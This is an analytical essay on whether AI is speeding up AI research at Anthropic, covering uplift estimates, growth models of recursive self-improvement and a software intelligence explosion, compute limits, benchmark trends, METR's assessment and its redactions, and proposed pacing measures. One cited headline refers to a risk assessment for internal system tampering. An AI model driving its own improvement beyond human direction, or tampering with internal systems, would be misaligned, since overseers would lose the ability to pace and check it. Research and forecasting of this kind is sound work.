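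Researchers produced eight times as much code, which Kwa takes as a sign that extra code has some value even without a matching increase in ideas. If every piece of code needed a matching amount of other work, researchers who used to spend half their day coding would need only twice as much code, because they could at most double their other work even if coding took no time. Under a range of less extreme assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work, the uplift stays within 3% of 2.8.

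The formula works only if researchers divide their time sensibly and new lines of code are worth as much as old ones. Kwa discusses several reasons to doubt this. AI may need more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor is about 1.8, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the formula gives an uplift of 2.1. People may also use agents more than is useful because they enjoy working with them. After weighing these problems, Kwa estimates the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic at about 2.5 and thinks it is probably above 2.

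Nate Rush, one of those at METR who disagree, replied that modest discounts are enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of what remains has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also warned against changing one's mind much because of a single measure.

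Kwa has a good response to the point about length. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The newest models don't seem to be much wordier than those just before them, so padding can't explain most of that rise. The objection about low-value code is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's own examples of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup, are the kind of thing Rush has in mind. Only Anthropic has the data to work out how much of the new code comes from such work.

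### Was the claim justified when Anthropic made it?

An uplift of either 1.6 or 2.5 would support the claim that AI had *begun* to speed up development, though the difference matters a great deal for forecasting. In the first quarter of 2026, code per person was 5.8 times the old level. Rush's discounts reduce that to 1.9 times, and the formula still gives an uplift of 1.4. The same discounts would eliminate the gain in the last quarter of 2025, although they are probably too large for a time when AI wrote less of the code. So the claim was probably true in March, but it might not have been true much earlier.

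Faster staff would normally mean faster development, unless something else slowed down to match. Anthropic found that code review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code. The company also reported in April, after interviewing the people who made the advances behind Mythos Preview, that they had done so without significant help from the AI models of the time. This is in tension with the company's statement a month earlier that AI was speeding up its development, but both can be true if AI was saving time on engineering while people still came up with the important ideas.

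The public evidence in March was much weaker than the claim. One of the two randomised trials had found a slowdown with older models, and the other was inconclusive. Most of the remaining evidence came from people estimating their own productivity. Anthropic's better evidence, the count of code per engineer, didn't appear until June. Even then, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that more AI-written code suggests the technology is helpful rather than "a great leap". That is a fair objection to talk of AI building its own successors, but the March claim required only that AI be a helpful tool.

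Anthropic was more specific in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

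## How improvements could compound

Anthropic said it made this forecast because its improvements compound. They could compound at a steady rate or a rising one, and the forecast is much bolder if the rate rises.

### Constant and rising growth rates

Growth at a constant rate can look like acceleration, depending on how it is measured. A time horizon that doubles every four months gains eight times as many hours each year as it did the year before, but the number of doublings per year stays at three.

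The growth rate rises only if each doubling comes sooner than the last. If better models do more of the research, the next doubling might take three months instead of four, and the one after that even less. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought this was happening. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

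### What it takes to double the pace

A developer can improve a model by training it with more compute or by finding a better method. Researchers call a method a compute multiplier if it gives the same result as training with more compute. For example, a method that gets the same result with half the compute is a multiplier of 2, and two such methods that work independently combine to a multiplier of 4. Effective compute is training compute times all the multipliers found so far.

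Let g_C and g_A be the number of times a year that training compute and the accumulated multipliers double. Effective compute then doubles g_C + g_A times a year. To double that rate while g_C stays the same, g_A has to rise to g_C + 2g_A. Dividing by the old g_A gives the factor by which the multipliers' growth must speed up:

2 + g_C/g_A

Suppose training compute doubles once a year and the multipliers double twice, for three doublings in total. Doubling the pace means six doublings a year. Training compute still supplies only one, so the multipliers must supply five, 2.5 times as many as before. If the original three doublings had been split evenly between training compute and the multipliers, the multipliers would have to go from 1.5 to 4.5, three times as many.

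In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra used this reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She started from the doubling of pace in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which she had not worked on. She put the factor for the multipliers at about 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

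Finding multipliers takes both labour and compute for experiments, which Cotra assumes are about equally important:

pace of discovery = (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

This has the same form as the equation Kwa used for code and other work. If AI adds only labour, doubling the speed of discovery takes 2² = 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

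But an uplift of about 6 is only enough to start progressing at the new pace. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and at the new pace they use them up sooner. Suppose the multipliers used to triple every year and have now been growing 2.5 times as fast for three months. They would be about 1.5 times as high as at the old pace. If the effort needed for further progress rises in proportion, labour has to make up for that too, and the required uplift goes from about 6 to about 14. So the uplift must keep growing just to hold the faster pace. Cotra estimated that an uplift of about 10 would be needed by November, though she thought it could be substantially higher or lower.

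Cotra compares an uplift of 10 in this sense to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. This speeds up research more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because people in a team have to explain things to and wait for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

### Is an uplift of 10 plausible?

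Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff were reporting informally, but such reports have been too high before. In July, Kwa estimated an uplift of only about 2.5. In Cotra's model, that would make the discovery of multipliers about 1.6 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. If Cotra is right, either the uplift roughly quadrupled within months or Kwa's estimate was much too low.

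The speed-up might also be smaller than twofold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. That would need an initial uplift of only about 2.6 to 3.2. Small differences in measured progress therefore imply very large differences in uplift.

The equal weighting of labour and compute matters just as much. If labour counted for 70% and compute for 30%, making discovery 2.5 times as fast would take an uplift of 3.7. With those weights reversed, it would take 21. Cotra argues that AI must speed up researchers by considerably more than it speeds up overall progress. That is the most trustworthy part of her argument, and her figure of 10 is much less certain.

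### When acceleration sustains itself

AI could speed up research a great deal without setting off a runaway process. Whether it does so depends on a contest between the extra effort that better AI provides and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists describe this contest with an equation for the growth rate of the software level, A, which stands for all the compute multipliers found so far:

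growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the pace of progress. It is lower if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the software level halves the pace for a given effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software allows those chips to run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, so research effort rises in proportion to the software level. Replacing E with A turns the equation into:

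growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

If λ/β is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is below 1, every improvement makes the next one take longer, even though AI researchers keep getting better. At exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate.

In this example, β is 1 and the software level takes six months to double the first time. The times are in months.

| λ/β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
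|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 121 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take just under three years when the ratio is 1.2 and about ten years when it is 0.8. With a ratio of 1.2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 46 months. That can't happen, because software needs some compute to do useful work, so at some point λ must fall or β must rise.

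The ratio also doesn't determine how fast progress would be at the start. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated that complete automation of AI research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If that happened in the example, all ten doublings would take about 15 months even with a ratio of 0.8, at which progress slows over time.

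### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from past growth rates. If software has improved and research effort has grown, both at steady rates, the benefit of extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, and λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software doubled 1.5 times for every doubling of effort, the ratio would be 1.5.

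Forethought made this comparison in a study of whether automating AI research would set off a software intelligence explosion. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts the ratio above 1. On this estimate, the first AI systems able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months, without new chips.

Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers. Companies were also buying far more compute for experiments during those years, so the method overstates how much of the progress came from researchers. Suppose labour and experiment compute grew equally fast and mattered equally. If the stock of chips then stopped growing, only labour's half of the benefit would remain, and a ratio of 1.5 would fall to 0.75. If compute had grown faster than labour, the ratio would be even lower.

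Better software may let researchers run more experiments with the same computing power. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model also halves the compute needed for any experiment that involves training one. But this helps only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of the same size as before. If they have to test a method on models close to the size of the best ones, experiments grow as the best models grow, and the savings disappear.

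Forecasters who account for fixed compute still disagree about whether the ratio is above or below 1, and some of them consider 1.6 near the high end of what is likely. Ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 lead to opposite conclusions, but the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in measuring research effort or software progress, so nobody can currently rule out either conclusion.

Recent experience favours the higher values, though only weakly. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. But the company's compute was growing quickly throughout, so this doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

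### Can extra labour replace experiments?

AI systems that do research may become so fast that they spend most of their time waiting for results. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to imagine abundant cognitive labour and estimate how much sooner ten years of ordinary progress would then arrive. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computers and didn't expect more labour to speed up progress enormously.

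How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. A good researcher might predict from a small test that an idea will fail, and so avoid running a large one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an equation in which σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace compute. The equation covers the whole range from thought that easily replaces experiments to thought that is useless without them.

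With equal weights on both, a hundredfold increase in labour and no extra compute would have these effects:

- When σ is 2, labour is a good substitute, and research goes about 30 times as fast.
- When σ is 1, which is Cotra's assumption, research goes ten times as fast.
- When σ is 0.5, labour is a poor substitute, and research goes 1.98 times as fast. Even infinite labour would only double the pace.

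If AI labour has made the discovery of multipliers 2.5 to 3 times as fast at Anthropic, then with equal weights σ can't be as low as 0.5. That would be some evidence for a long acceleration, but it only tests a tenfold increase in labour. If σ were 0.8, for example, the first tenfold increase would still help a lot, but the pace of discovery could never exceed 16 times the original, so a bottleneck that seems mild today may become severe later.

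### When people become the slow step

Amdahl's law applies to AI development because the steps people still do limit the overall speedup. Suppose an engineer used to spend 80% of the time writing code and 20% reviewing it. If AI makes writing ten times as fast, the whole job is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the job would be only five times as fast unless AI also helped with review.

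Anthropic has started to automate review by having Claude check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the company's code. Anthropic ran this check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. It would have missed the rest, so Anthropic still has good reason to have people review important changes. In the example above, halving the review time would raise the maximum gain from five to ten.

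Anthropic also wrote, in its June essay on Claude's role in its research, that its staff were coming up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. An organisation that quickly notices which step is holding it up will gain more from AI than one that only makes its fast steps faster. Anthropic suspects that noticing these bottlenecks quickly may become the most important skill an organisation can have.

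Anthropic also argued that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never becomes good at choosing what to research. People would set the direction, which Anthropic put at a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. This argument supports a large but limited speed-up. If setting direction takes 5% of the original effort and people do it no faster than before, research can become at most 20 times as fast, and improving Claude adds very little once it does the other 95% almost instantly.

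For acceleration to continue beyond that, the human share has to keep shrinking, which Anthropic thinks might happen. It points out that models used to fail at other things that seemed to need judgment, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and then got good at them. These cases show that models can learn skills that seem out of reach. But developers can check an explanation of a joke immediately, while they may have to wait months to find out whether a research direction was good, which gives them much less to train on.

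### The supply of chips

All these calculations become more favourable if companies can keep buying more compute. The total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Growth was faster during the surge of 2023. Some of the recent growth came from Broadcom, which doubled its shipments of compute from TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in one quarter, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

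Anthropic's compute purchases have grown faster than the total supply. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a dollar buys at least as much compute each year as the year before, Anthropic's share of new capacity is growing by at least about 1.6x a year. At that rate, a 10% share would become 100% in about five years. So Anthropic can't keep outgrowing the supply at this rate for long, though it probably could until the forecast's deadline in March 2028.

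When growth in a company's compute slows to the pace of the whole market, its methods have to improve faster to compensate. Suppose its training compute grows fourfold a year and the multipliers from better methods grow threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold, the multipliers must grow 4.8-fold to keep effective compute growing 12-fold. AI would have to speed up research considerably just to maintain that pace.

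Newer chips are also better suited to running agents than their raw compute figures suggest. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in raw compute. Companies can therefore run many more AI researchers than the growth in chip sales alone would allow. Experiments that train new models may not benefit as much, in which case the number of AI researchers will grow faster than the computing power they need to test ideas.

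AI companies need the same chips for research and for serving customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. A company short of chips has to divide them among serving customers, running its own AI researchers and letting those researchers run experiments. Serving customers pays for next year's chips, so even a company that cared only about rapid progress couldn't use all its chips for research. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as outstripping supply.

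Despite these constraints, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That year covers most of the time left before the prediction's deadline. Compute limits are a stronger argument against expecting decades of runaway growth than against expecting unusually fast progress in 2027.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In June, Anthropic described three ways the trend could continue. The growth model helps show what each would require.

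In the first scenario, progress stalls. Apparent exponential growth could be the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. More compute and data may not produce good research judgment, and developers may need a new idea as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's frontier models. Or chips and electricity could run short. In the model, a stall would mean that ideas get harder to find faster than AI can add research effort, or that compute stops growing.

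Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because progress hasn't yet slowed on any ability it can measure. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on the standard S-curve, something at a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at 90% of its original rate. Researchers would struggle to notice such a small change in noisy benchmark results, so growth could already have begun to slow.

In the second scenario, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. Anthropic thought the evidence pointed to this scenario. It imagined companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, a gain of 100-fold to 1,000-fold per person. Amdahl's law implies that for a 1,000-fold gain, people could spend no more than a thousandth of the original effort on choosing directions and checking results, however good the AI was. A 20-fold gain would also be astonishing, and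 much less would have to go right.

The third scenario is recursive self-improvement, in which people would mostly oversee and verify the work. The pace would then depend on compute and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods. The equation for a fixed stock of chips describes this case. Even with full automation, research would slow down after its initial jump if λ/β were below 1, and bottlenecks elsewhere, such as clinical trials, would remain.

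The March forecast could come true without the third scenario. If people kept directing research but AI let them do it twice as fast for two years, most readers of the announcement would probably consider the progress dramatic enough to fulfill the forecast. The forecast would be unlikely to come true if the first scenario began soon.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers may also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that AI companies needed to go slowly enough to stay safe. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

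*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved over 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

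The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the training delay to make very little difference. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. A six-week delay in training can postpone capabilities by only a few days because other research continues. Staff can still look for compute multipliers in November and December and use whatever they find in the run that starts in January.

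Amodei's other measure is a waiting period between finishing a frontier model and using it to improve future ones. Anthropic will try 14 days, and Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90. The wait directly slows the feedback loop, and Lifland expects it to have a larger effect than the first measure. He estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

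Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead to superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because each generation of AI models starts work on the next one later. They aren't larger still because researchers can keep using the previous generation, which is only slightly worse.

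Limiting compute would slow progress more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable. They estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company in their example starts at 64%. If it cut its experiment compute to 15% and nothing else changed, Cotra's formula implies that it would find new multipliers about half as fast. The AI systems doing research run on the same chips, so the real effect would probably be greater.

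All these forecasts assume that AI research is about to accelerate sharply, so they are less informative if λ/β is low. The AI Futures Project also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, which gives it a reason to emphasise how little the milder measures achieve. But its main point about the six-week delay doesn't depend on its support for a pause. If research continues while a training run waits, most of the progress is only postponed until the run begins.

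A delay at one company would affect the March forecast even less if its competitors kept going. In June Anthropic wrote that pausing alone would mainly change which company led. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. Companies in several countries would have to accept the same conditions, and verification would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

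## Whether overall progress has sped up

If AI improvements are compounding at a rising rate, models should be getting better overall faster than they used to. Checking this requires a measure that covers many abilities and still works after the best models have mastered older tests. Most of the argument has been about the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks.

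### One score from many benchmarks

A plain average of benchmark results would mislead, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. A weak model tested on easy problems could beat a strong one tested on hard problems. Epoch AI therefore estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. It uses this formula:

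expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

Suppose a is 0.2 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 100. A model with a capability of 120 would score about 98% and one at 130 about 99.8%, so the benchmark barely separates them. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, they would score 12% and 50%. As long as some models have scores on both benchmarks, all the results fit on one scale, and the index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate.

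The units are arbitrary, so the useful figure is the number of points gained per year. The best models' scores have tended to rise in a straight line, and researchers interpret a bend in that line as a change in the pace of progress. If scores rise 15 points a year before the bend and 30 points a year after it, they conclude that progress has become twice as fast. This assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

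Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks to the public ones. AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores, and outsiders can't recalculate them. Anthropic may pay more attention to its own benchmarks when it trains models, which would make its progress look faster on the AECI than on the public index.

### The jump to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a graph of AECI scores in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The scores had risen steadily for years, but Mythos Preview scored roughly eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. At the old pace, that gain would have taken about six months.

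To express the jump as a change in slope, Anthropic had to choose where the line bends. With the bend at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The later bend gives a much steeper line because the same jump is spread over a shorter time.

The factor of 4.28 depends almost entirely on one model and its release date. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the score would have risen half as fast since Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the new trend would continue.

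The jump also has ordinary explanations. Anthropic credited it to its own researchers rather than AI. Mythos Preview also seems to belong to a new class of models larger than Opus, and a larger model can bring a gain that doesn't repeat until the next increase in size. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, returned to the old trend. If AI had made all of Anthropic's research much faster, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, though it may have come too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much.

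In April, Anthropic estimated that AI was less than doubling the pace of its overall progress. It thought a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing from AI.

### METR's assessment

The best evidence on whether the change lasted comes from METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

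Anthropic also let METR see scores for unreleased models, measures of how training was going, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR relied on Anthropic's records and on the researchers who could explain them.

METR learned when most of Anthropic's staff could start using each model. Using these dates put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It also accounted for the months a company can spend using a model before releasing it.

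METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. In its main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. As Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how difficulty varies among the tasks in a benchmark. Different choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. That range runs from almost no change in pace to a year now bringing almost three years' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

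Drawing on the index and other evidence, some of which it couldn't publish, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits the limit to well-specified tasks, and people may have seen much less improvement on messier work.

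Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes the finding slightly more credible, since the team wasn't just confirming a view it already held.

Even a steady factor of 1.9 would only just satisfy the weakest reading of Anthropic's forecast. Two years at that rate would bring as much progress as 3.8 years at the old one. If the old pace also held before March 2024, the three years to March 2026 brought about 3.4 years' worth of progress at that pace, and the five years to March 2026 about 5.4, because the last five months were already fast. The pace would have to rise further for the next two years to bring more progress than the previous five, let alone far more.

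### Why other developers' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR considered two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

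If Anthropic tuned its models less than its competitors did, 1.4 could be too low. Suppose a competitor led at first with scores that were five points too high, and Anthropic then took the lead with accurate scores. The combined record would start too high and end at the correct level, so it would understate the recent improvement. But if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, 1.4 may be closer to the truth than 1.9.

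Anthropic may also have started from an unusually slow period. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's thread, points out that the slope of the public ECI trend roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, caused most of that change. The slope for Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled, so each company seems to have sped up once rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

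On this reading, Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, only later. This is a good explanation of how the acceleration began. It fits the lower figure for the whole industry and doesn't assume that AI did any of the research.

Outsiders can use other companies' public benchmark results to help tell the two explanations apart. OpenAI's engineers also have powerful coding agents, so if AI assistance is now the main cause of Anthropic's gain, progress in OpenAI's models should speed up for a second time. If it doesn't, catching up becomes a more likely explanation.

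### One jump or a lasting change

For months, a single jump can look much like a lasting acceleration, but the two lead to very different forecasts. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year. A jump that adds five points puts Anthropic four months ahead of the old trend, and if scores then rise at the old rate, it will still be four months ahead in March 2028. If the yearly rise doubles to 30 points instead, the lead grows by a year every year.

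The evidence from public models alone is consistent with the less dramatic reading, in which Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress continued at the same pace after it as before. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of this reading but accepts that it was reasonable to argue for it.

The scores available in August fitted it too. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) repeated AECI figures shared by a social media user: 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5, and 162.79 for an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. About 14 weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and 15 July, the last date covered by Anthropic's August risk report. A gain of 3.9 points in that time is about 14 points a year, slightly slower than the old trend. This is a rough check, because the true interval between the two models may have been different. SC Media's *Anthropic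 details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) also reported that Anthropic considered Model 2 a smaller leap than Mythos Preview.

Adding newer internal models to the data made a lasting change more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, it raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a single jump no longer fit the data well.

AI progress may have jumped once and then continued at a faster rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fitted the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the model to start affecting research raised the slope to 1.69 times the old one. Dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

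Researchers need time to learn how to use a better model, and the next model then takes time to train, so any help from Mythos Preview would show up in models that came well after it. This delay is another reason to doubt that AI caused the acceleration in late 2025, even if it is causing much of the acceleration now.

All these fits use few models with large margins of error. Dprkay also suspects that the index may tend to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers then train models with those benchmarks in mind. If so, the index could hide a real acceleration. Hard tests are also in short supply. In the August risk report, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of automated research than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,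 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR report on public models, also described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Lorica calls this estimate tentative. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

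The 80% applies only to the extra progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, the extra is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. With the industry-wide figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives only about 1.3 times.

Some public evidence supports a large role for AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. According to 新智元, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of a set of Anthropic's real research tasks, about eight percentage points more than Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's researchers succeeded on 85%.

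But Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring as a major factor, and one of them considered it the biggest. Another researcher preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human direction, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. If METR is right, the present acceleration comes mainly from AI helping people, and the company is still some way from recursive self-improvement.

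### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, measures from intermediate stages of training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

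This matters most for the 80% estimate. Outsiders can argue about the AECI graph, as dprkay did, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause, so outsiders can't judge how strong those reasons are. Even METR, which saw everything, was unsure. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is believable, because a detailed account of which methods worked would help a competitor, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares.

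There were other limits on METR's independence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. METR disclosed these problems, which makes its judgement easier to trust, but outsiders still can't reproduce its conclusions.

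### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

The estimate of a doubling has a practical use because Anthropic wrote a similar figure into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the rules on which safeguards apply at which levels of capability. Anthropic brought the current version into effect on 8 July 2026. In Cotra's summary, the company reaches the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress when it meets two conditions:

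- It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the highest rate it had sustained before AI played much part in AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Expected progress counts toward the threshold, so Anthropic can meet it before it has a model that shows the pace has doubled. The policy also requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, not that AI's own contribution double the pace.

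In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double, but the private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

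METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside its November assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. These positions are compatible because AI can make research much faster without having caused a catastrophe or being about to cause one.

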